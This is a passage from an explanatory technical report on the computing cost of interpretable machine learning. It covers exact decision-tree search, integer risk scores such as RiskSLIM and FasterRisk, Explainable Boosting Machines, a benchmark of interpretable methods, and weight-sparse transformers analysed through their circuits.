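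The program therefore spends most of its running time proving that its list is the best possible. Someone who only wants a good list could stop it after a few seconds, but would not know how close the list was to the best one. The proof is useful when a short model predicts badly. If a greedy program produced the model, the fault may lie with the program or with the requirement that the model be short. An exact program rules out the first explanation, at least for the training data and conditions it was given. Angelino and colleagues argue that people can then check whether an adequate transparent model of that kind exists before turning to a black box.

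### From lists to trees

A tree branches both ways at every question, so there are many more trees than lists of the same depth. GOSDT, the program introduced in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), applies the same idea to groups of examples. For each group that a tree might create, it keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best subtree's score. The bounds get closer as the search proceeds.

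The medicine example shows how much work this can save. Suppose the program has already tried x1 at the top and found the perfect tree, with a score of 0.04. It then tries x3, the nurse's guess, at the top, which puts 500 patients on each side. Making a side a leaf adds 0.21 to the score, 0.01 for the leaf and 0.20 for its 200 mistakes. Splitting the side adds at least 0.02, because even a perfect split creates two leaves. Each side therefore adds at least 0.02, and the whole tree scores at least 0.04. No tree that starts with x3 can beat the one already found, so the program drops all of them after two additions.

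The program also avoids solving the same problem twice. Patients who are over 70 and diabetic form the same group whether the tree splits on age or diabetes first, so the best subtree for them is the same. The program stores this subtree and looks it up the next time, which is called caching. With 10 yes/no features, there are 80,640 ways to answer four different questions in sequence, but they lead to only 3,360 distinct groups.

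Storing the answers takes memory. Angelino and colleagues mention an earlier exact method that could run into memory problems because it first listed every possible leaf. Newer programs seem to need less memory, since van der Linden and colleagues ran theirs with a 4 GB limit on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

If a user stops GOSDT early, it reports how far the current tree could be from the best one. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), many other programs that use caching typically produce an incomplete or lopsided tree when interrupted, and a greedy program might have produced a better one in a fraction of the time.

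### The price of a continuous column

Most exact programs accept only yes/no features, so a numeric column such as blood pressure must be split into yes/no features that each test a threshold, with up to one threshold between each pair of neighbouring values in the data. The added features slow exact search sharply, but having many thresholds adds little to CART's running time because it can sort the column and scan it once.

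Babbar and colleagues measured the effect on samples of 2,000 rows from four tables. Keeping every possible threshold produced between 3,000 and 5,000 yes/no features per table. They estimate that the full tables would produce around 100,000, which would make the search extremely computationally intensive. By the simple count used earlier, going from 50 features to 4,000 makes a four-level search about 41 million times larger.

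The common remedy is to keep only some of the thresholds. One way is to cut each column at fixed points, for example into ten equal-sized groups. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) instead chooses thresholds using a black-box reference model made of many one-question trees, which standard software can train quickly. A program collects the thresholds the model's trees use, then drops the least important ones until dropping another would make the reference model worse. In the experiment by Babbar and colleagues, this left 40 to 60 features per table. The resulting trees had almost the same training score as trees trained with every threshold, and training was orders of magnitude faster.

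The proof of optimality is weaker, though, because it covers only trees that use the remaining thresholds. An exact program may prove that its tree is the best of these even though changing "over 140" to "over 137" would improve it. Some programs work on the original numbers instead, but Babbar and colleagues note that one of these, Quant-BnB, handles only trees of up to three levels.

*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* also uses the reference model to guess bounds. If the black box misclassifies 30 patients in some group, the program uses that count as an estimate of the fewest a small tree would misclassify, and discards candidates accordingly. Together, the guesses generally made GOSDT and another exact program, DL8.5, 10 to 100 times faster, and the trees predicted new cases nearly as well as the black box. When a guess is wrong, the program can discard the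 best tree. The organisation also has to train a black box before it can train the interpretable model this way.

### Searching only the top of the tree

Babbar and colleagues went further and gave up the proof of optimality. Their program, SPLIT, relies on the observation that greedy choices do less harm near the bottom of a tree. They listed all the near-optimal trees for six tables and checked how often each question was the one a greedy method like CART would have chosen. The choices generally matched more often further down the tree. The first question affects every patient, but by the bottom each question affects only a few, so replacing a bad one would improve the tree little.

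For a tree of five levels, SPLIT works in three steps:

1. It considers every arrangement of questions for the top two levels, and completes each one greedily.
2. It keeps the top two levels of whichever completed tree scores best.
3. It replaces each greedy lower part with the best possible subtree for the examples that reach it.

In the worst case, ignoring constant factors and caching, an exact search of five levels with 100 yes/no features takes about 10 billion operations per row of data, while SPLIT takes about 4 million. LicketySPLIT, a faster version that looks only one level ahead at a time, takes about 250,000, and greedy training takes about 500.

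The measured time savings are smaller than the worst-case savings, because the exact program already avoids most of the worst-case work through branch and bound, but they are still large. The Bike dataset has 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington and 99 yes/no features. GOSDT needed about 1,000 seconds to find a five-level tree for it, close to the time limit of 1,200 seconds, while SPLIT needed about 10 seconds and LicketySPLIT about one. On the COMPAS data, with 6,172 people and 39 features, SPLIT and LicketySPLIT both found trees with fewer than 10 leaves and an error of about 31.9% on new cases, in roughly a second. When the penalty on leaves was so high that the best tree was tiny, all the programs finished in about a second and SPLIT was sometimes the slowest. These times come from one machine with 24 processor cores and 300 GB of memory, much more than a small organisation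 is likely to own.

SPLIT and LicketySPLIT have a weaker guarantee than GOSDT. On the training data, their trees never score worse than a fully greedy tree grown under the same limits and choosing splits in the same way. In tests with trees of five levels, their scores were very close to the optimum, in some cases within 0.001.

Looking one level ahead solves the medicine example. With x1 at the top, a greedy program picks x2 next, because x2 now determines the outcome. But looking one level ahead would fail if the outcome depended on three medicines in the same way. After x1, neither of the other two would appear to help, so the program would use the nurse's guess instead. It would have to look two levels ahead, and further for longer combinations.

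The same shortcut helps people who want a choice of trees. A table usually has many trees that score almost as well as the best, and together they are called the Rashomon set. A doctor might reject the top-scoring tree because it requires an expensive test, and prefer one that scores a fraction of a point lower. Listing the whole set takes much longer than finding one tree. For ten resampled copies of the Bike table, an exact program took 14,330 seconds, about four hours, while a version of SPLIT called RESPLIT took 194 seconds. On that table, 370 of the 380 trees RESPLIT returned belonged to the set. On two of the other five tables, only 53% and 60% did, although nearly all the remaining trees came close to qualifying.

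### What exact search gains

Rudin and colleagues argue against greedy training using the example of Monk 2, a small standard dataset on which CART grew a tree with 16 leaves and GOSDT grew one with 9. Angelino and colleagues, who include Rudin, argue more generally that an interpretable model has to be so small that only heavy optimisation will make it accurate, and that shortcuts tend to produce models that are either inaccurate or too big.

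Other researchers found no such advantage. Zharmagambetov and co-authors reported in 2021 that CART often predicted better than GOSDT and another exact method, and they doubted that the exact methods' trees should be called "optimal". In a 2007 test, Nijssen and Fromont's exact program beat a version of C4.5 when both used numeric columns divided into the same ranges and required the same minimum number of examples per leaf. But C4.5 did better on most datasets when it could use the original numbers without that minimum.

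Van der Linden and colleagues traced most of the disagreement among these studies to tree size. In the 2021 comparison, CART could grow trees 30 levels deep, while the penalty on GOSDT was so high that its trees had at most 3.4 leaves on average. Studies that held both methods to the same depth had mostly favoured exact search.

The largest comparison of exact trees and CART so far used 109 real datasets and tuned both methods. With the same depth limit, exact trees averaged 1.3 percentage points more accurate on new cases at three levels, 1.6 at four and 1.7 at five. Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than exact trees of five levels, but its trees were five times larger. On a dataset of electricity prices with 10,000 training examples, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the exact tree had 8 leaves and CART's had more than 100.

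The main benefit of exact search is a smaller tree. If nobody has to read the model, CART can reach the same accuracy by adding leaves, but then one might as well use a black box. If someone does have to read it, an organisation that can only run CART loses between one and two points of accuracy on average. That loss is real, but it hardly prevents anyone from building interpretable trees. The loss is sometimes much larger than average, and Babbar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it reached 10 points on some tables.

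The comparison could be biased toward exact search. The team that ran it also developed STreeD, the exact search program it used. To keep the computing manageable, the team chose tables with at most 50 columns, at most 8 of them numeric, and gave CART the same pre-cut columns as STreeD. Using pre-cut columns probably matters little, because a check on some of the tables with the original numbers gave similar results. Wide tables with many numeric columns remain largely untested.

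The same study found evidence against two common objections to exact search, including the claim that greedy training catches up when there is more data. On artificial data generated from a tree with 8 leaves, CART with the correct depth limit stopped improving at 98% accuracy, however many examples it received. Without the limit it reached 100%, but its trees had 11 leaves on average. More data gave stronger support for CART's early splits but did not change them.

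The other objection is that an exact program fits the noise in the training data too closely. This happened on small samples when the researchers fixed the tree's depth and did no tuning. It stopped when they chose the tree's size by cross-validation, training on part of the data and checking each size on the rest. With tuning, exact trees handled noise better than CART. Tuning adds computation, because for trees with five levels the researchers compared up to 32 sizes on five divisions of the data.

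### Large tables and deep trees

The practical limits have moved a long way since 2021, when ten minutes sufficed for thousands of rows and tens of features. Van der Linden and colleagues timed STreeD on artificial tables with a limit of four levels:

| Yes/no features | 10,000 rows | 100,000 rows | 1 million rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | seconds | seconds | minutes |
| 150 | seconds | minutes | minutes |
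| 200 | seconds | minutes | over 2 hours |
| 250 | minutes | minutes | over 2 hours |
| 300 | minutes | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

A clinic with 10,000 records and a few dozen well-chosen questions is well within these limits. Training time grows only in proportion to the number of rows, but adding features or levels increases it more steeply. Van der Linden and colleagues consider trees of more than five levels hard to train exactly. Babbar and colleagues left GOSDT and a second exact program out of their tests at six levels because both took much longer on deeper trees. For tables with many features, van der Linden and colleagues advise either using greedy training or having an expert in the field first select and construct a few meaningful features, which replaces computing time with skilled labour.

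*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) shrinks the table that the program has to search. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) makes deeper trees possible by using approximate answers.

Faster search cannot help when no small tree fits the data. If an outcome depends on whether an odd number of ten facts are true, a tree needs all 1,024 leaves. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, suggests decision diagrams for such patterns, because their separate branches can join again further down. For the ten facts, two branches are enough, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far", so the whole diagram contains at most 19 questions.

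## Scoring systems, additive models and measured training times

Scoring systems are even easier to use than small trees, but good ones are hard to find. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke. A table converts the total to a risk, from 1.9% for no points to 18.2% for six. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reports that a panel of experts chose the features and points for CHADS₂. A program that builds such a score from data has to pick a few features and a small whole number of points for each, and the restriction to whole numbers makes the search much harder.

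### Why rounding is not enough

Without the whole-number rule, finding the points would be easy. Logistic regression, a linear formula for probabilities, adds up a coefficient for each fact that is true of a patient, plus a constant, and converts the total s into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Its usual measure of error, the logistic loss, is convex, so a program can quickly find the best coefficients when they can be any numbers. A simple shortcut is to find these coefficients first and then round them.

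Suppose the coefficients for four facts are 1.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the constant is −1. Rounding gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, so three of the four facts no longer affect the score. Doubling the coefficients first gives 2.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, which round to 3, 1, 1 and 1. The constant doubles to −2, and the risk table halves the total to undo the doubling.

| Coefficients | Risk with only the first fact | Risk with only the other three |
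|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 55% |
| Rounded | 50% | 27% |
| Doubled, then rounded | 62% | 62% |

Plain rounding makes two similar patients look very different, while doubling first keeps them close.

Finding a good multiplier is awkward, though. The three coefficients of 0.4 round to 0 until the multiplier reaches 1.25, and the error jumps at that point, so a program can't move smoothly towards the best value. The program also has to decide which way to round each number. Rounding three coefficients of 0.4 down to 0 takes 1.2 off the total of a patient with all three facts, whereas rounding one up and two down takes off only 0.2. With ten features, there are 1,024 ways to round for every multiplier.

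*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem with starting from the lasso. Leaving only a few features requires a heavy penalty, which also shrinks the remaining coefficients. This makes the formula worse than it needs to be even before rounding.

Trying every possible score is practical only for the smallest tables. If points run from −5 to 5, there are about 38 billion ways to choose five features out of 36 and give each a nonzero whole number of points. Finding the best score is NP-hard, both because the number of features is limited and because the points must be whole numbers.

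### RiskSLIM

Ustun and Rudin's program, RiskSLIM, finds the best score and proves that it is the best. It minimises

average logistic loss + C₀ × number of features

over all scores whose points are whole numbers in a chosen range. C₀ is the amount of loss the user would accept in order to drop a feature. Users can add rules of their own, for example that the score may use at most three age thresholds.

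RiskSLIM uses integer programming software, a general-purpose tool for optimisation problems with whole-number variables. This software works best when the function to minimise is made of flat pieces, but the logistic loss is curved, so RiskSLIM approximates it with cutting planes. Each plane touches the loss at one point and, because the loss is convex, never rises above it. The planes therefore give a lower bound on the loss of every possible score.

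An example with one coefficient, w, shows how the bounds lead to a proof. Suppose w can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the loss is (w − 1.4)², and the first tangent lines are at 0 and 3.

1. The lowest bound is −0.84, at w = 1. The actual loss there is 0.16, so the program adds a tangent at 1.
2. The lowest bound is now −0.64, at w = 2. The actual loss there is 0.36, so the program adds a tangent at 2.
3. The lowest bound is now 0.16, at w = 1, which equals the loss already found there. No other value can do better.

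Checking all four values directly would have been just as quick, but with 20 coefficients, a single plane bounds every combination of points at once. The program uses the training data only when it calculates a new plane, so for a fixed number of features the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

The standard cutting-plane method solves a complete whole-number problem after adding each plane, and these problems get harder as planes accumulate. Ustun and Rudin tried it on an artificial table designed to be difficult, with 50,000 rows and 20 features. It stalled in the 86th round, and its score was still poor after six hours. RiskSLIM instead runs a single branch-and-bound search and adds a plane whenever the search finds a whole-number solution. On the same table, it came within 10% of the best value in 9 minutes and found the best score in 234 minutes, then spent the remaining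 time trying to prove that this score was the best.

Those times are for a basic version of the program. The full version also improves each score it finds by changing one coefficient at a time until no single change helps. Ustun and Rudin say it can solve many real problems to proven optimality in minutes. They used it with Massachusetts General Hospital to build a score that predicts seizures in intensive care. The proof of optimality also lets a user measure how much each requirement reduces performance, by comparing the best possible scores with and without it.

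### FasterRisk

FasterRisk gives up the proof for speed. It works in three steps:

1. It finds a good short formula with ordinary decimal coefficients. It starts with the best single features, keeps the ten best formulas, tries adding one more feature to each, and again keeps the ten best. This is called beam search.
2. It swaps features in and out one at a time to collect other formulas that are nearly as good.
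3. It tries 20 multipliers on each formula and rounds the coefficients one by one, each time choosing the coefficient and direction that do the least damage given the rounding so far.

Choosing five features out of 36 this way takes at most 1,376 trial additions, compared with 376,992 possible sets of five. The shortcut relies on a good set of five containing a good set of four. It can fail when two features are useful only together, as greedy training did with the two medicines. Keeping ten formulas instead of one makes failure less likely.

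Liu and colleagues do prove a limit on the harm from rounding:

added loss ≤ √( n · Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢ xᵢⱼ)² · uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) )

Here n is the number of cases, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for case i, lᵢ limits how steeply the loss for case i can change during rounding, and uⱼ is the fractional part of coefficient j. The factor uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) is 0 when the coefficient is a whole number and largest when its fractional part is one half, so a good multiplier brings the important coefficients close to whole numbers.

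To compare the speed of the two programs, Liu and colleagues gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes for each score.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Largest score RiskSLIM finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer from mammograms | 961 | 14 | all sizes tested |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 8,124 | 113 | 7 features |
| Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | 36 | 4 features |
| Response to bank marketing | 41,188 | 55 | 3 features |
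| Rearrest (COMPAS data) | 6,907 | 134 | 2 features |
| Loan default | 10,459 | 1,917 | 1 feature |

FasterRisk took less than five minutes on every dataset. It took less than 100 seconds on Dutch criminal records with 20,000 rows and 2,024 features. The experiments ran on a server with 48 cores and 768 GB of memory, but used only two cores because using more gave no further speedup.

RiskSLIM had the most trouble with the last two tables, where Liu and colleagues had converted numeric columns into yes/no features. In the COMPAS data, seven columns became 134 features, many of which overlap heavily, such as "age at most 30" and "age at most 31". Such extra features also slow exact tree search.

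A timeout does not leave the user with nothing, because RiskSLIM returns the best score it has found. Those scores were generally less accurate than FasterRisk's, however, and giving RiskSLIM an hour changed little. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the mammogram data, FasterRisk produced this score, with an AUC of 0.853 on new cases:

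- irregular shape: 4 points
- age 60 or over: 3 points
- spiky margin: 2 points
- oval shape: −2 points
- clearly bounded margin: −5 points

A 65-year-old with an oval lesion and neither kind of margin gets 1 point, which corresponds to a 42.4% risk of cancer. The same run also produced a score that uses "age 45 or over" instead of "oval shape" and has an AUC of 0.859, so a doctor can choose between the two scores.

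FasterRisk's shortcut can outperform RiskSLIM, even though RiskSLIM proves its answer is the best, because the two programs search different sets of scores. In RiskSLIM, one point always multiplies the odds of the outcome by e, or about 2.7, and the proof covers only scores on that scale. FasterRisk's multiplier can change the size of a point, and in the mammogram score one point multiplies the odds by about 1.36.

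The comparison comes from the paper that introduced FasterRisk, although Rudin worked on both programs. An organisation that needs special constraints on the model or a proof of optimality may still prefer RiskSLIM. A few minutes on two cores is hardly an obstacle for one that just wants an accurate score.

### One curve per feature

The second score from the mammogram data gives 1 point for an age of 45 or over and 3 more for 60 or over. Together these points form a crude curve for age, which goes from 0 to 1 to 4. An additive model allows a curve of any shape:

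s = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

This constraint is milder than a scoring system's. The model can use every feature, and the curves can take any values, so a program can start with flat curves and improve them a little at a time instead of choosing among billions of separate combinations.

The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, is a widely used way of doing this, and *InterpretML* (2019) introduced it as part of a software package. Boosting means building a model out of many small trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Ordinary boosting lets each tree use any features. An EBM allows each tree only one feature and takes the features in turn:

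1. Divide each numeric column into bins that hold about equal numbers of cases.
2. Start with the same prediction for everyone, and calculate how far off it is for each case.
3. Grow a small tree that predicts these errors from the first feature alone.
4. Multiply the tree's output by a small number, the learning rate, and add it to that feature's curve.
5. Recalculate the errors and do the same for the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first, and repeat for many rounds.

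The bins save time because the program has fewer thresholds to try, and *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the loss of accuracy as small. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) explains that the bins stay fixed during training. The trees are simple. In the version for outcomes with more than two categories, from *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018), the program limits the number of leaves and averages trees grown on random resamples of the data.

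Suppose that young patients without diabetes stay in hospital for 2 days, old patients with diabetes for 6, and the other two groups for 4, with equal numbers in each group. The first prediction for every patient is the mean, 4 days. On average, this is one day too high for young patients and one day too low for old ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, a tree on age lowers the age curve by a tenth of a day for the young and raises it by a tenth for the old. A tree on diabetes then changes the diabetes curve by the same amounts. After 44 rounds, both curves are within 1% of their final values of −1 and +1 days. With a learning rate of 0.01, this would take 459 rounds.

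The small steps are meant to handle overlapping features. If the table contains the same column twice, a learning rate of 1 gives the whole effect to whichever copy comes first and leaves the other with a flat curve. With a rate of 0.1, the first copy gets about 53% of the effect and the second 47%, and at 0.01 the split is almost even. The order of the features therefore hardly matters, but training takes many more rounds. *InterpretML* accordingly describes EBMs as "somewhat slower than similar methods" to train, though among the fastest to make predictions.

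### What a reader can follow in an EBM

Training may use thousands of trees, but nobody has to read them. A tree that splits only on age produces a step function of age, and the sum of many such trees is also a step function of age. The program can therefore replace all the age trees with one table that lists a value for each age bin. To check a prediction, a person looks up one value per feature and adds them. A doctor can also look at the curve for blood pressure and notice if it falls where it should rise.

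Doing this for 40 features is tedious, and no one could memorise the model as they could CHADS₂. When the model predicts a probability, the values add up on the scale of s, so the same step on a curve changes the risk by different amounts for different patients. Overlapping features can also mislead readers. In the example of the duplicated column, each curve shows only about half of the effect, so a reader who looked at one curve would underestimate how much the column matters.

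An additive model also misses effects that depend on a combination of features. In the earlier example of the two medicines, both curves would be flat. EBMs can add terms for pairs of features, and one such term would capture the effect, but the reader would also have to study a two-way table. If the outcome depended on three medicines in the same way, terms for pairs would miss the effect too.

### A benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods

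*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy and training time of interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for classification (here, predicting one of two outcomes). It tested nine methods on regression and seven on classification, with EBMs, greedy decision trees, nearest neighbours and IGANN in both groups. Nearest neighbours predicts from the most similar past cases, and IGANN builds an additive model's curves with small neural networks. The study did not include RiskSLIM, FasterRisk or any other scoring system.

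The researchers divided each dataset in four ways and tested the models both on ordinary new cases and on cases with a different mix of outcomes from the training data. This required more than 14,000 evaluations, each with up to 50 settings of the method, for a total of over 700,000 training runs. They kept the models fairly small, for example by limiting greedy trees to six levels.

For regression, EBMs were the most accurate, followed by IGANN, symbolic regression and a lasso that could also use powers and products of the columns. Symbolic regression searches for a formula built from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms. Plain linear formulas, greedy trees and nearest neighbours were less accurate. When the mix of outcomes changed, the leading methods mostly kept their ranks, but greedy trees and the lasso with powers and products dropped in the ranking.

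There was no such ranking for classification. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes was clearly worst, while the rest overlapped. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would do best on a dataset from properties such as its size and how much the two outcomes overlap. This worked reasonably well for regression but hardly at all for classification. An organisation with a classification problem therefore has to train several methods and compare them, which adds to the cost whichever one it uses.

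### Training times and the "interpretability tax"

The methods fell into this order by training time:

| Task | Slowest | In between | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | IGANN, then the lasso with powers and products | EBM, generalised linear models | nearest neighbours, greedy trees, lasso, linear regression |
| Classification | IGANN, then GOSDT | EBM, logistic regression | nearest neighbours, greedy trees, naive Bayes |

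Symbolic regression is missing from the table because the researchers let it search until the time limit. Tripling the limit on ten of the larger datasets barely changed its accuracy.

GOSDT, the exact tree program, took about 100 times as long as greedy training. Billa and colleagues call this kind of slowdown an "interpretability tax". They apply the term to methods that search for unusually small models and to methods that fit complicated curves. Both can take up to 100 times as long as simpler methods.

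The name is misleading, since the fast methods in the comparison are interpretable too. Greedy trees, linear regression, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes all train quickly, and so does the plain lasso, even though it produces sparse formulas. The lasso with powers and products is slow because it has to consider many more terms, 23,425 for 50 columns if the program multiplies up to three together. That model is more flexible than a linear formula but harder to read, so the extra training time goes towards accuracy rather than interpretability.

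GOSDT fits the name better, because it produces the same kind of model as greedy training and the extra time makes the trees smaller. Its trees had far fewer nodes but were slightly less accurate. The settings may explain the lower accuracy, because Billa and colleagues never set the penalty on leaves below 0.01, while greedy training had no such penalty. Van der Linden and colleagues found the same imbalance in an earlier comparison that favoured greedy trees.

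Training times were short despite the 100-fold slowdown. Every job ran on one processor core with 16 GB of memory and no graphics processor, which an ordinary laptop can match. The final training of each model was limited to 300 seconds. If GOSDT took about 100 times as long as greedy training and stayed within this limit, greedy training typically took about three seconds or less.

Choosing the settings takes longer than the final training. The researchers allowed 6,000 seconds for choosing them on each split of the data, so the full procedure for one method on one dataset could take up to seven hours on a single core. A small organisation could run all seven classification methods on one dataset over a weekend. This would take at most 49 hours, and probably far less, since several of the methods train quickly.

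Because of these limits, the benchmark also doesn't measure how long the slow methods would take to finish. EBMs, for example, trained for at most 200 rounds. In the hospital example, 200 rounds are enough at a learning rate of 0.05, the highest the researchers tried, but at 0.01, the lowest, the curves would reach only 87% of their final values. Symbolic regression has to test each candidate formula on every row, and Billa and colleagues advise against it for very large datasets.

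The benchmark compares training times only among interpretable methods. Because it includes no black boxes, such as random forests or large neural networks, it cannot show that interpretable models take longer to train overall. Compared with the fastest interpretable methods, however, a black box could save little time, because the final training of a greedy tree takes only a few seconds.

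## Neural networks and language models trained to be interpretable

Scoring systems, small trees and additive models all need input columns that already mean something. Photographs and sentences don't come with such columns, so a program first has to compute useful quantities from the pixels or words. Neural networks do this well, but people usually can't tell what a network's intermediate quantities represent. Designers who want an interpretable network therefore have to constrain its inner workings, and the extra computing depends largely on how much of the network they constrain. Constraining the last step adds little, while constraining every parameter can multiply the computing by up to a thousand.

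### Comparing with stored examples

A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of the training pictures. Ordinary layers first turn each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network also stores prototypes, which are embeddings of typical patches, and gives each class k a score:

score(k) = Σⱼ w(k, j) × similarity between prototype j and the patch that matches it best

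Suppose a network for bird photographs has two prototypes for the cardinal, a red crest with a weight of 2 and a thick orange beak with a weight of 1. If the best matches in a new photograph have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the score for "cardinal" is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.3. A person can look at the matching patches and redo the calculation.

Training typically has stages that an ordinary network doesn't need:

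1. Gradient descent adjusts the layers and the prototypes together. Extra penalties pull the patches of each picture towards prototypes of its own class and away from those of other classes.
2. The program replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest real patch in the training pictures, so that there is something to show a reader.
3. This replacement changes the scores, so the program freezes the embeddings and fits the weights again.

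The second stage takes one pass through the training images, and the third is usually a convex problem, like fitting a simple linear formula. Tuning takes more computation, because someone has to choose the number of prototypes and the strength of each penalty. Trying every combination of three values for three settings takes 27 training runs.

The reader can see which patches matched, but not why the early layers gave them similar embeddings. Two wings might match because of their shape, colour or lighting.

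### Concepts that somebody has to label

A concept bottleneck model predicts the outcome from its estimates of named concepts. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be 20 findings, including the narrowing of the joint and the size of any bone spurs, and the outcome might be the severity of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees with the estimate for bone spurs can correct it and get a new prediction.

One way to train such a model is to minimise

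error on the outcome + λ × total error on the concepts

If λ is too small, the model can fail to learn the concepts, and the unit named "bone spurs" may measure something else. The model needs about as much computation as an ordinary network because the concept layer is tiny.

The labels are the main expense, because hospitals already record diagnoses but few record 20 separate findings for every X-ray. Labelling 10,000 X-rays for 20 concepts takes 200,000 judgements. At ten seconds each, that is about 556 hours of a radiologist's time, or 14 working weeks. Having a second radiologist check the labels doubles the time.

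Newer versions get the labels from other models. A language model proposes a list of concepts, and a model trained on captioned pictures estimates how well each concept fits each picture. This removes most of the labelling, but a radiologist still needs to check the results because the second model may respond to the type of X-ray machine instead of to bone spurs. Checking 500 of the pictures by hand would take about 28 hours.

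The labels don't guarantee that the concepts carry only their stated meaning, whether or not they are borrowed. If the later layers receive 0.71 for one patient's bone spurs and 0.73 for another's, training can use that small difference to pass on information about the outcome that has nothing to do with bone spurs. The model then fails Barbiero and colleagues' condition that its concepts mean what the reader takes them to mean. Rounding every estimate to yes or no reduces the problem but may make the predictions worse. Leaving an important concept off the list may also make them worse.

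### Holding most of the weights at zero

Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks leave a network's early layers unconstrained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrained a whole language model. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Most are transformers, networks whose attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all the weights (the parameters that connect one unit to another) are non-zero. Each unit is therefore connected to so many others that it tends to take part in unrelated calculations, and a single concept can be spread over many units.

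A team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, most of them with eight layers. After every step of gradient descent, the training program keeps the largest weights in each layer's weight matrices and sets the rest to zero. A weight set to zero can become non-zero again if a later step makes it large enough. Training starts with a dense model, and the number of weights allowed to be non-zero falls steadily over the first half of the run. By the end, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero in the sparsest models. The program also sets all but the largest quarter of the units' outputs to zero.

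The program keeps the largest weights at each step rather than searching for the best set of non-zero weights, a task that resembles the hard problem of best subset selection. This method gives no guarantee about the result, and Gao and colleagues believe that it explores the possible sets inefficiently.

### Finding and measuring circuits

Even a very sparse model is too big to examine in full, so Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, the small parts of a model that carry out particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

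For each task, a second program searches for the smallest circuit that still does the job. It gives every node (roughly, every unit or channel) an on/off switch, and fixes any node it turns off at that node's average value. It then minimises

error on the task + penalty × number of nodes left on

The search targets a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. The measure of interpretability is the number of non-zero weights between the remaining nodes, averaged over the tasks. Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted Python code equally well.

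The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first unit to locate the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The researchers wrote in a forum post that the circuits are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard.

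Another circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and uses a high average to detect nesting. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues tried long lists on the full model, with no nodes removed, and it made the predicted mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because the researchers had not used these mistakes to find the explanation.

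Finding and reading circuits also takes compute and researchers' time. The search needs tuning for each task and model, which took 256 runs per task, or 5,120 runs for 20 tasks. Gao and colleagues then spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. The 100-fold slowdown of exact tree search matters less in practice, because the search often takes only minutes and the finished tree needs almost no computing to use.

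When the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer of them to be non-zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while allowing the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A developer can therefore use more computing to make a model more interpretable without making it less capable, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The team hopes eventually to match the capability of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but does not expect to train leading models this way.

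A model made almost entirely of zeros is still expensive to train because of the design of graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. Their fastest circuits, called tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a block of 128 by 256 has only about 33 non-zero weights out of 32,768. The chip still has to load the whole block and do all the multiplications, including the unnecessary ones by zero.

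A program can skip the zeros by looking up the position of each non-zero weight and fetching it separately, but then it can't use the tensor cores. On Nvidia's H100 chip, tensor cores perform about 989 trillion operations a second and the remaining circuits about 60 trillion. Skipping zeros therefore has to remove about 94% of the work to match the tensor cores' speed, before counting the time taken to look up positions. Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero. Recent chips can also exploit a regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, but this at most doubles the speed.

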